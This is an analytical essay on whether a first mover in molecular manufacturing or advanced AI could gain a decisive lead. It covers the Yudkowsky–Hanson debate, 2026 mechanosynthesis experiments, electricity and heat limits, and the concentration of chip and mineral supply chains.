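In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler argued that a state with replicating assemblers and automated engineering could build advanced weapons very quickly and in huge quantities. He thought that somebody would develop assemblers first and that nobody could suppress research everywhere, so the most important question was who would form the "leading force", the group ahead of all others. He hoped that democracies would take the lead together and build defences before anyone hostile had the technology.

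Writing for the Federation of American Scientists, Phoenix similarly argued that no country or company could safely let a competitor control molecular manufacturing, and that a country with a temporary lead would be tempted to strike before losing it. Phoenix thought the likely result was either global domination, with the winner denying the technology to everyone else, or a series of increasingly destructive wars. *Small Machines, Big Choices*, by Treder and Phoenix, lists both a fast arms race leading to global war and worldwide oppressive government among the risks.

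Gubrud thought a decisive lead was unlikely. Developing assemblers early would be very expensive, but the cost would fall steeply as supporting technologies improved, so a country that spent heavily to be first would gain at most a few years. Nuclear weapons would deter it from attacking until its new weapons were very refined, and even then the leaders of a democracy might refuse to start an unprovoked war. Meanwhile, its rivals would be hurrying to catch up.

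Gubrud's argument about cost is weaker than the argument about deterrence. If the leading country's factories double every day, a rival that starts two years late may find that the leader has already occupied most of the useful territory in the oceans or in space. The leader could do this without attacking a nuclear power. Gubrud expected disputes over such resources to be the most serious source of conflict, even between democracies.

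### Yudkowsky and Hanson on a week's lead

In November 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether a small lead in such technologies could result in world domination. In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky imagined a hundred groups working on self-copying factories, one of which succeeded a week before the others. Freitas had calculated that some replicating machines could spread across the Earth in two days, so a week's lead might seem enough.

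Yudkowsky then gave two reasons why it might not be. First, the winner would need weapons or surveillance systems to govern the world, and engineers would still have to design them. Second, self-copying comes in degrees. A machine might make 90% or 99% of its own parts and still need a chip from outside. If 25 countries were racing and sharing some of their results, then by the time one country's machines could copy themselves completely, the others would have machines almost as good and would still have their nuclear missiles.

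Yudkowsky was willing to believe that molecular manufacturing could arrive gradually, without giving anyone a sudden advantage, mainly because design is difficult. He found the assumptions in *Nanosystems* suitably cautious except about debugging, where Drexler assumed that a failed part would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. Software shows how much debugging matters. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it takes millions of them to make computers do what people want.

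Yudkowsky worried more about one organization doing both research and production. Today, if a laboratory makes a battery 50% better, someone has to build a factory before the discovery affects anyone, and rivals have years to respond. With nanofactories, an army could upgrade its equipment at once. Yudkowsky then added "uploads", computer emulations of human brains that could do research at 10,000 times human speed. At that speed, a 50-minute lead gives a team almost a year of extra work, which it could use to make the emulations even faster.

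Hanson (2001) answered in *Dreams of Autarky*, an essay first written in 1999, that people who think about the future underestimate how much everyone depends on everyone else. The worldwide division of labour made people rich, and Hanson doubted that they would give it up. Besides control over atoms, a factory that made everything would need complete automation, including automated quality control, waste management and recovery from errors. That would require AI far beyond anything that existed then.

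Yudkowsky agreed that automation would probably increase gradually. Hanson replied that even fully automated factories might specialize, each making a few things very well and shipping them to the others. Yudkowsky pointed out that most computers instead contain a general-purpose processor and do their own work, though they could cheaply send it to faster specialized machines elsewhere. Hanson answered that both computing and manufacturing were probably well adapted to present conditions, and that nobody knew how those conditions would change.

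Hanson also warned that belief in a winner-take-all race could create one, because each side would then refuse to share or trade. Yudkowsky accepted that this could happen with some technologies. He thought the most likely case for molecular manufacturing was that one participant would pull ahead if they all kept their discoveries secret, but nobody would dominate if they shared them. He expected AI to be worse, because one participant might be able to take over even after a long period of sharing.

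Yudkowsky and Hanson were closer on molecular manufacturing than the title *Total Nano Domination* suggests. Yudkowsky's case for a dangerous lead requires a factory that can make everything it needs, and research fast enough to keep improving it. Hanson's case for gradual progress requires specialists to stay more efficient than a self-contained factory, and inventors to keep learning from one another. Hanson had already accepted in a 2007 paper that self-copying could give the first owner a large and sudden advantage. The size of that advantage would depend on how expensive manufacturing had been just before, and its suddenness would depend on the copying time, the length of the lead and the supply of designs ready to use.

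The history of ordinary nanotechnology, which now mostly means new materials, coatings and electronic components, fits Hanson's expectation. *Nanotechnology in a Globalized World* (Clunan, Rodine-Hardy and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 60 countries had followed the United States in setting up national programmes between 2001 and 2014. The United States still led, but no country had a monopoly. The report also judged nanotechnology unlikely to provide the basis for new weapons of mass destruction. However, none of these programmes produced a factory that could copy itself, so their spread is weak evidence of what would happen after somebody built one.

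### Is it physically possible?

The best-known critic of the proposal was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Smalley argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat, because a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms and there is no room for enough manipulators to control them all. He also argued that the fingers would be sticky. Manipulators are themselves made of atoms, so an atom they are carrying might not come off.

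Drexler replied that assemblers would not need a finger for every atom. Enzymes and ribosomes already guide reactions by holding whole molecules in the right position. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and asked how a water-based system could make materials like steel or silicon. Drexler said the proposal in *Nanosystems* used mechanical positioning without water or enzymes. They published their final exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. None of the experts GiveWell interviewed in 2015 suggested that the exchange had settled the question.

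The US National Research Council considered the proposal in a 2006 review requested by Congress. According to GiveWell, the council identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations but did not accept them as a reliable guide to future factories. It concluded that nobody could yet predict the speed, error rates or energy efficiency of such systems, and recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, reporting that it had seen no peer-reviewed evidence that such machines were possible. GiveWell thought this criticism was aimed mainly at the free-moving assemblers of *Engines of Creation*, so it might not apply to factories.

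GiveWell found no scientific consensus on molecular manufacturing. The people it interviewed generally thought some form of the technology was possible in principle but doubted particular parts. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who works with scanning microscopes, expected it to work only with a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, another physicist, doubted that researchers could use soft machines made of biological molecules to build the rigid ones Drexler wants. GiveWell described its review as shallow and did not try to judge the technical arguments itself.

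Advocates' forecasts have been too optimistic so far. In 2003, Phoenix had very little doubt that molecular manufacturing would arrive within 30 years and thought it might take only ten. In 2015, Drexler and Phoenix told GiveWell that a dangerous or transformative version might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Both ten-year periods have passed without a nanofactory. These were the earliest dates the forecasters considered possible, and the second depended on substantial investment, which no public programme has made on the scale required.

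### What laboratories can build now

The work closest to Drexler's proposal comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface. CBN reverses this by holding a flat silicon chip above a surface covered with upright molecules, which act as the tools. Each molecule has three legs and, at the top, a pair of carbon atoms capped by an iodine atom.

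*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company adds carbon to the chip. The researchers first remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to create a reactive site. They use a voltage to strip the iodine from a tool, switch the voltage off and lower the chip towards the tool in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking an image after each step to check for changes. Once the tool's pair of carbon atoms has bonded to the chip, pulling the chip away detaches the pair from the tool. All this happens in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

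The researchers used nine tools to place nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X shape. They also added a second pair on top of a first to make a chain of four. The chain matters because a factory has to build upwards as well as place atoms directly on a surface. Each type of step succeeded between 84% and 97% of the time. Building two four-atom chains side by side takes four steps, and multiplying the success rates gives about a 70% chance of finishing without a mistake. At 93% per step, only about one attempt in 1,400 would get through 100 steps.

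A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), is directly relevant to Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. The researchers used the same tool on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. They then made a tool with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium. The stronger bond kept the carbon pair attached to the tool, and the tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. They used it to remove about ten atoms in sequence, and could sometimes pick up a stray atom, which they call a preliminary form of error correction.

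Stickiness was a problem in these experiments, but careful design of the tool or the surface overcame it for two reactions. The results do not show that a similar solution exists for every reaction a factory would need. The experiments are also very far from a factory in scale, since a kilogram of carbon has more than 10^24 times as many atoms as the X. The method cannot make the microscope, vacuum chamber or cooling system it relies on, so it can still reproduce essentially none of its own equipment.

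Drexler has favoured a different route, starting with biological molecules that assemble themselves. One such method, DNA origami, folds long strands of DNA into chosen shapes, and a single batch can contain billions of copies. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports that problems with stability, scale and manufacturing still limit its use. Drexler envisages a printer made of such molecules that would work in liquid, with a precision of about a nanometre, and build the parts of stiffer and more precise machines. Jones's doubt is about this transition to stiffer machines.

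### Has AI shortened the path?

AI has made several of the necessary tasks easier. Protein design is the clearest case, because *Engines of Creation* proposed proteins as the parts of the first molecular machines. For decades, researchers could hardly predict how a new protein would fold. AI models can now predict the shapes of most proteins and design new ones to order. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) counts this progress, and laboratories where software and robots plan and run experiments, among the advances that bring Drexler's vision closer. It still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal.

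AI can also operate the instruments. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States has developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. Similar AI would help CBN's researchers, who take an image after every small movement and have to recognize from it which reaction has occurred. Blue and colleagues mention machine learning as one way to classify the images.

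Song Fengqi, a physicist at Nanjing University, predicted that atomic-scale manufacturing could see a wave of industrial development within ten years (Gao 2026, *专家共议原子级制造 10年内或将迎来产业发展新浪潮*). Other experts at the same event expected AI and automation to speed up trial and error. But the field includes single-layer materials and less damaging ways to cut chips, which could become large industries without leading to a nanofactory.

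None of this measures how much time AI has saved. Faster design helps only if design is the bottleneck, and CBN's papers suggest that preparing surfaces, making tools and checking results take much of the effort. AI could have a much larger effect if it could run thousands of such experiments at once, or simulate reactions reliably enough that researchers could skip most of the experiments.

### How AI and nanofactories would strengthen each other

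More capable AI would address two of the reasons Yudkowsky and Hanson gave in 2008 for expecting slow progress. Yudkowsky thought design and debugging would hold back the owner of a nanofactory, and Hanson thought a self-contained factory would need AI that did not exist. A developer with millions of AI engineers could supply both the design work and the AI. It could design weapons, robots and computers before the first factory was finished, so the owner could start making them on the factory's first day.

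The factory would in turn supply hardware, which is what AI developers lack most. *Nanosystems* describes computers that carry out 10^16 instructions a second per watt. Today's AI chips perform a few trillion simple operations a second per watt, so the improvement would be several thousandfold, although an instruction is not quite the same as an AI chip's operation. With such computers, the owner could run far more AI on the same electricity. That AI could improve the factory, which could then make better computers.

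The order in which the technologies arrive would affect who benefits. In Yudkowsky's story, nanofactories come first and many countries have them, so extremely fast computers already exist when somebody develops digital researchers. Evidence as of 2026 suggests the opposite order, with capable AI arriving while nanofactories remain distant. The leading AI developer would then have the best chance of inventing molecular manufacturing, and a lead of a few months in AI could also become a lead in physical production.

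The experts GiveWell consulted thought a sudden leap would be very unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely, unless a government ran a secret project like the Manhattan Project. An AI developer might be able to run such a project with very few people. But it would still need instruments that can position atoms, and people or robots to operate them, and only a few laboratories have both. Outsiders might first notice the project when the developer bought one of those laboratories or hired most of its staff.

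## Would energy supply hold the leader back?

Energy shortages would slow a leading AI developer, but they would also slow its rivals, and a rich developer can buy its way around many of these shortages. In the United States, a new power plant typically starts operating about five years after its owner requests a grid connection, whereas only a few months separate the leading AI developers. If robots or nanofactories multiplied the world's industry many times over, waste heat would eventually limit further growth, and money could not easily remove that limit.

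### How much electricity AI uses

In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee comes next, at 946 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment raise a site's peak demand to roughly 1.2 to 1.4 times that of its computing hardware.

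The record power draw for a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, the largest site would draw about 3.6 gigawatts by May 2028. The largest site planned for then, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, would draw about 2.3 gigawatts. Growth may therefore be slowing, although someone could still build a larger one by then, because the fastest builders go from empty land to a working site in under two years.

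Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, estimate that American data centres of all kinds used 192 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their central projection is 464 terawatt-hours in 2028 and 649 in 2030, when data centres would use 11.8% of US electricity, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, gives a similar range of 9% to 17% in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026). Smith and colleagues start from expected shipments of computer equipment and do not model power shortages, so their projection shows how much electricity the equipment would use if the grid could supply it.

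In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that data centres' electricity use worldwide will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, when it would be about 3% of global demand. The largest technology companies expected to raise their investment by 75% in 2026, but the agency kept its projection close to the previous year's because supply bottlenecks had made faster growth less likely.

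### Why new power takes years

The owner of a proposed power plant has to ask the grid operator for a connection. The operator then studies whether its lines can carry the extra power and which upgrades they need. The American Public Power Association, summarizing a July 2026 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that plants and batteries totaling 2,061 gigawatts were waiting for a connection, more than the capacity of all existing US power plants. The typical project took over five years from request to operation. Many of these projects will never be built. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%.

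The queue has begun to move faster. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) puts the median wait at 4.8 years for projects that started up in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5. But a connected project can't deliver its power if the lines beyond it are full. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but cannot get it to where they need it. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, cite an IEA estimate that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in advanced economies.

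Equipment is scarce as well. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between power lines and buildings, used to take two to two and a half years to arrive and now take four or five, according to the NYU Development Research Institute's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. The United States imports many of them, some from China. A developer can order a transformer while waiting for a grid connection, so these delays overlap. Shortening the longest delay therefore helps only until another delay exceeds it.

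Local opposition can stop a data centre project that has everything else it needs. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026. Residents have a financial reason to object. Arshad cites research at Cornell University estimating that data centres raised wholesale electricity prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area in 2025. Across four regional grids, data centres paid only $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused.

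These obstacles are already delaying construction. The NYU institute found that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Fortune that 50% to 60% of projects would probably miss their developers' one-to-two-year schedules.

### Ways around the grid

A data centre can avoid the queue by generating its own power. A third of planned US data centres are due to do so, mostly with gas, according to research reported in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Some states now require large sites to supply their own power. But a site that relies on its own generators needs spares for breakdowns and sudden rises in demand. The IEA calculates that such a site has to build 30% to 70% more capacity than it uses. Turbines are also in short supply, so on-site gas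 may not be faster than waiting for the grid. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of the American projects have started clearing land or building.

The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centre demand by 2030, mostly in the United States. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts total US data centre capacity at 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026. On-site gas could therefore add a lot of power, but most developers would still need the grid.

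Flexible demand might help sooner. Grid operators build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. A data centre that agrees to cut its use in those hours can sometimes connect earlier. If it shut down completely for 88 hours a year, it would lose only 1% of its computing time. Its operator can pause a training run for an afternoon, but not a service that customers are using. Batteries let a site keep running while it draws less from the grid. They also smooth out the demand from AI servers, which can swing by more than half of the servers' rated power within a second.

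Developers can also build abroad, but few countries generate enough electricity for many sites of this size. Epoch AI (2025) calculated that 30 gigawatts equals about 5% of average electricity demand in the United States and 90% in Britain. The United Arab Emirates has agreed with the United States to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At full power, the campus would use about a quarter as much electricity as the country now generates. A foreign site also depends on the host government and may be harder to defend. The IEA notes that attackers have targeted data centres in conflict zones.

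In March 2025, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* called electricity the tightest limit on American computing capacity. Later evidence is more mixed. The capacity of specialized AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, which a hard limit on power would have prevented, and the IEA now lists a shortage of memory chips as well as of turbines and grid connections. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that grid connections and electrical equipment are causing the longest delays, and that fuel is a much smaller problem.

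If AI went from human level to superintelligence in six months, nobody would have time to build more power plants, and the leading developer would have to rely almost entirely on sites it had already built or nearly finished. It could still do much more with those sites by making its AI more efficient. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer three months ahead of a rival with equal electricity could do about 1.8 times as much work. Scarce power would limit how many copies of a model the leader could run, but it would not take away its lead.

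### The United States and China

China has far more electricity to offer its AI developers than the United States does. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Yew and Wen, about 2.4 times as much as the United States. It plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of capacity between 2026 and 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. Wind and solar farms usually run well below their maximum output, but even if the new renewable plants averaged only a fifth of their capacity, they would supply an average of about 200 gigawatts, equal to 40% of average US generation in 2025. OpenAI has warned that this "electron gap" threatens American leadership in AI.

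So far the extra electricity has not given China more computing power. Everlyn and colleagues count just over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity there, less than half the American total. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* (2026) argues that local governments competed to build data centres and that many are now underused.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite pictures of cooling equipment to estimate that the four main AI buildings at Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. Colossus 2 has a little over three times as much power but about 14 times as much computing capacity. Part of the difference is because one of Huawei's buildings was not yet running. The rest is because Huawei can't make enough chips, and its chips do less computing per watt than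 Nvidia's.

Energy therefore holds back American developers more than Chinese ones, whose main problem is chips. If China solved that problem, it could probably install new chips faster than the United States could power its own. An American lead that looked secure because of chip supply might then shrink quickly.

### Who gets scarce power?

AI developers can afford to pay far more for electricity than most other users. Epoch AI estimates that building an AI data centre costs about $29 billion per gigawatt, most of it for chips and other computing equipment. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt used continuously for a year costs about $530 million. Smith and colleagues assume that an AI chip lasts five years, over which the electricity would cost $2.6 billion, or 9% of the construction cost. A doubling of the electricity price would be a minor problem for such a site, but it could close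 an aluminium smelter, which spends about a third of its budget on power.

Scarcity therefore favours companies rich enough to reserve turbines years ahead, pay for spare generators and outbid other customers. Several companies can do this, though universities and small developers have little chance of competing with them. The five largest sites that Epoch AI expects by 2028 will serve Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX. Energy shortages may protect this small group from newcomers, but they also make it hard for any one member to pull ahead of the others by expanding suddenly.

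No one controls enough of the electricity supply to choose which AI developer leads. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each of AI's inputs is and treats electricity as an exception, because no firm dominates the market and the problem is slow construction and approval. A utility can delay a project in its own area, but the developer can look elsewhere. American electricity is therefore a bottleneck but not a chokepoint, unless the national government decides to allocate it.

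### If robots built the power plants

All these delays depend on people designing, approving and building power plants at roughly today's speed, but in an industrial explosion, robots would do most of the construction. After the first doubling of US electricity generation, which Binder expected to take about four years, growth would depend on how quickly power plants could supply the energy to build more of them.

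A solar panel in a sunny place produces as much energy in about a year as its manufacture used. If robots used all of that energy to make more panels, capacity could double about every eight months, or every 16 months if they used half. World solar capacity has recently doubled about every three years, so even the slower rate would be much faster than today's. Panels also need power lines, storage and minerals, any of which could run short first.

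There is enough land for solar power to grow far beyond today's electricity use. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), which is an average of 3.3 terawatts (trillion watts). A solar farm in a sunny region averages about 20 watts per square metre of land, so supplying all of the world's electricity would take about 163,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Tunisia. Covering a tenth of the world's land with such farms would produce about 300 terawatts, which is about 90 times today's electricity use, or between six and seven doublings.

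Nuclear power needs much less land, but the plants take longer to build. China finishes a reactor in five or six years, while the two newest reactors in the American state of Georgia took about a decade. Robots could speed up the work if regulators approved standard designs. Fuel would then become a problem. Known recoverable uranium amounts to about eight million tonnes, enough for about 120 years at today's rate of use. If reactors of the present kind supplied all of the world's electricity, this uranium would last only about 11 years. Breeder reactors, which turn the unused part of uranium into fuel, could stretch the supply at least fiftyfold, and seawater contains far more uranium than known ores do.

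### The limit set by heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, however cleanly they produce it. The world now uses energy of all kinds at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 0.04 watts per square metre, too little to affect the global climate much. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would trap about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warm the planet by about 3°C. Human energy use would add the same amount of heat if it reached about 2,000 terawatts, 100 times today's level.

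If the world's energy use grew by 2% a year, it would take about 230 years to reach this limit. If it doubled every year, it would take less than seven. At that rate, a country starting at 3 terawatts, about what the United States uses now, would reach the limit on its own in just over nine years. An industrial explosion on Earth could reach it within a decade of getting up to full speed.

The limit is not absolute. Solar panels add less heat than reactors because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway. A leader could also reflect sunlight back into space, move its factories there, or accept a hotter planet. But other countries would suffer from the heat too, and would have a reason to object well before the leader reached 2,000 terawatts.

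### How much energy would nanofactories need?

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), Freitas estimated how heat would limit self-copying machines in the "grey goo" scenario. He assumed the machines would need about 100 megajoules to turn a kilogram of living matter into more machines, roughly twice the electricity it takes to smelt a kilogram of aluminium. If they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they would take about 20 months to consume all living things. Faster machines would give off more heat and be easier to detect.

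At the same figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram, a nanofactory making one kilogram a day would need roughly 1.2 kilowatts, as much as a small electric heater. The table shows what happens if a one-kilogram factory and its copies double their total mass every day.

| Daily doubling | New factories made that day | Average power needed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 524 tonnes | 0.6 gigawatts | New Carlisle's computers: 1.04 gigawatts |
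| 30th | 537,000 tonnes | 621 gigawatts | Average US generation in 2025: 506 gigawatts |
| 33rd | 4.3 million tonnes | 5 terawatts | Average world electricity use: 3.3 terawatts |
| 42nd | 2.2 billion tonnes | 2,545 terawatts | Heat equal to doubled carbon dioxide: about 2,000 terawatts |

An owner with as much power as the New Carlisle computers use could complete 20 doublings, which would give it about a thousand tonnes of factories. After that, it could add only about 900 tonnes a day, too little to complete the next doubling in a day. Reaching a million tonnes would therefore take more than three years instead of another ten days.

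Drexler's factory design in *Nanosystems* would avoid the shortage of electricity by using an energy-rich raw material. The factory would turn acetone, a common solvent, into diamond and combine the acetone's hydrogen with oxygen from the air to form water. This releases about 17 megajoules per kilogram of diamond, so in principle the factory could power itself. But the thirtieth doubling alone would use about 860,000 tonnes of acetone, more than the world now makes in a month, and producing more would take energy and ordinary chemical plants.

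The owner could instead have the factories make solar panels. Suppose a one-square-metre panel and its supports weighed one kilogram, about a tenth as much as today's, and delivered an average of 40 watts. It would take 29 days to generate the 100 megajoules used to make it. If all the power went into making more panels, capacity would double every 20 days, and an owner starting with one gigawatt could match average US generation in about six months. With panels as heavy as today's, that would take about five years.

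Energy would therefore limit how fast the owner could add factories from about the third week until it ran out of land for panels or found a better source. That would greatly reduce the value of a short lead. A week's lead would give the owner about 27% more factories than its rival, instead of 128 times as many.

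## Would chips and minerals hold the leader back, and who controls them?

A shortage of advanced chips would slow a leading AI developer, and a shortage of certain minerals could eventually do the same. But installed chips keep working after new supplies stop, so a cut-off would reduce a lead over a year or more and do little against one that became decisive within months. Unlike electricity, chips and minerals are controlled by a few firms and states that can refuse to sell them, which limits the AI leader but gives those suppliers power. For example, ASML makes every machine that prints the most advanced chips, and China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in electronics.

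### How concentrated is each step?

In August 2026, Akimitsu measured most steps of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which American antitrust agencies use to judge how concentrated a market is. If participant *i* has a share *s*ᵢ of the market,

HHI = 10,000 × Σ *s*ᵢ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make all high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Squaring and adding shares of 57%, 22% and 21% would give 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174, which is the score Akimitsu reports. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal participants that would produce the same score.

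| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |
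| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |

The quality of the data varies. The gallium figure comes from official US statistics, while those for memory and packaging come from market research firms. Akimitsu leaves out the squared shares of small participants that a source lumps together, so the scores are lower bounds. For example, packaging scores 8,100 (90²), but it would score 8,200 if a single firm held the other 10%.

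The figure for AI models is the least reliable. It comes from one day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, and it counts a cheap model as much as a leading one, so there could be far fewer companies at the frontier than the index suggests. Akimitsu also groups the developers of frontier models by country. That index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026, because almost all of these developers are American or Chinese.

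The index also doesn't measure how badly a buyer needs the product. Gallium scores more than twice as high as high-bandwidth memory, but a memory shortage would affect AI more directly. AI processors are made mostly of silicon, and gallium goes mainly into the power electronics, lasers and radio components around them.

### Why losing supply is worse than paying more

If a product costs *C* to make and uses a quantity *x*ᵢ of an input with price *p*ᵢ, the input's share of the cost is θᵢ = *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ/*C*. For small price changes,

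∂ ln *C* / ∂ ln *p*ᵢ = θᵢ

This means a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θᵢ percent. Suppose gallium makes up 0.01% of the cost of a device. If the price of gallium rose tenfold, the device would cost only 0.09% more to make. But if the manufacturer could not get any gallium, it could not make the device.

Whoever controls a mineral chokepoint can therefore threaten far more damage than the mineral's sales would suggest. World gallium output in 2025 was only 909 tonnes. At $1,000 a kilogram, that would sell for about $900 million, roughly Amazon's revenue for half a day.

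AI chips make up much of the cost of a data centre. A company that dominates their supply, as Nvidia does, can charge customers high prices or refuse to serve them.

### Ore is widespread, but refineries are not

The index for minerals rises at each stage from the ground to the refinery.

| Mineral | Reserves (HHI) | Mining (HHI) | Refining or processing (HHI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 |
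| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 |

China refines 79% of the world's cobalt but has only 1.3% of the reserves. It processes 93% of the world's graphite and has 32% of the reserves. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both graphite and rare earths, the metals used in the strongest magnets, but produces almost none of either.

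Gallium has no ore of its own. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains tiny amounts that refineries can recover during processing. Western refineries handle about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product between bauxite and aluminium, but recover almost none of the gallium. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc operations could supply five times current world production of gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared.

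China's position therefore depends mostly on plants that other countries could also build. Gallium production would be quickest to add, since a refinery needs only extra equipment. A new mine usually takes a decade or more from discovery to production, and refining rare earths also requires skills that Chinese companies have built up over two decades. Investors hesitate to fund a new producer because a Chinese competitor could sell below cost until the newcomer failed. A government can remove that risk by guaranteeing a minimum price or promising to buy the output.

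### American controls on chips

ASML and TSMC are foreign companies, but they rely on American technology, which gives the US government legal power over many of their sales. With its allies' help, the United States has kept the most advanced lithography machines out of China.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Each has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's chips will provide roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia's. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, lacks the newest chipmaking machines, so it cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC. Somala and Bye expect China to have its own versions of these machines only after 2030, and think Huawei will probably stay about four years behind Nvidia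 until then.

Memory is another obstacle. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei plans to compensate by connecting thousands of weaker chips into one system and, from 2030, by stacking layers of circuits, though Nvidia reportedly plans to start stacking in 2028.

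The shortage also reduces China's influence abroad. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips to other countries, so a government that the United States refuses to supply can't easily buy them from China instead.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

In November 2026, Cottier and Bye estimated how many chips were running at Huawei's Horinger site, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They looked for signs of activity in satellite images, such as water vapour above a cooling tower, and used Huawei's past sales to infer which chips each building contained. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022.

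Horinger therefore has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which has more than any other AI data centre. This estimate is highly uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval for Horinger of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will match 141,000 H100s by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to equal or slightly exceed Horinger.

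These estimates show that the controls have restricted China's supply of chips, but its best open-weight model is only about three months behind the leading closed models. Chinese developers can distil American models and have access to more computing power than Huawei supplies, including from foreign chips in China and chips rented elsewhere.

### Closing the gaps in the controls

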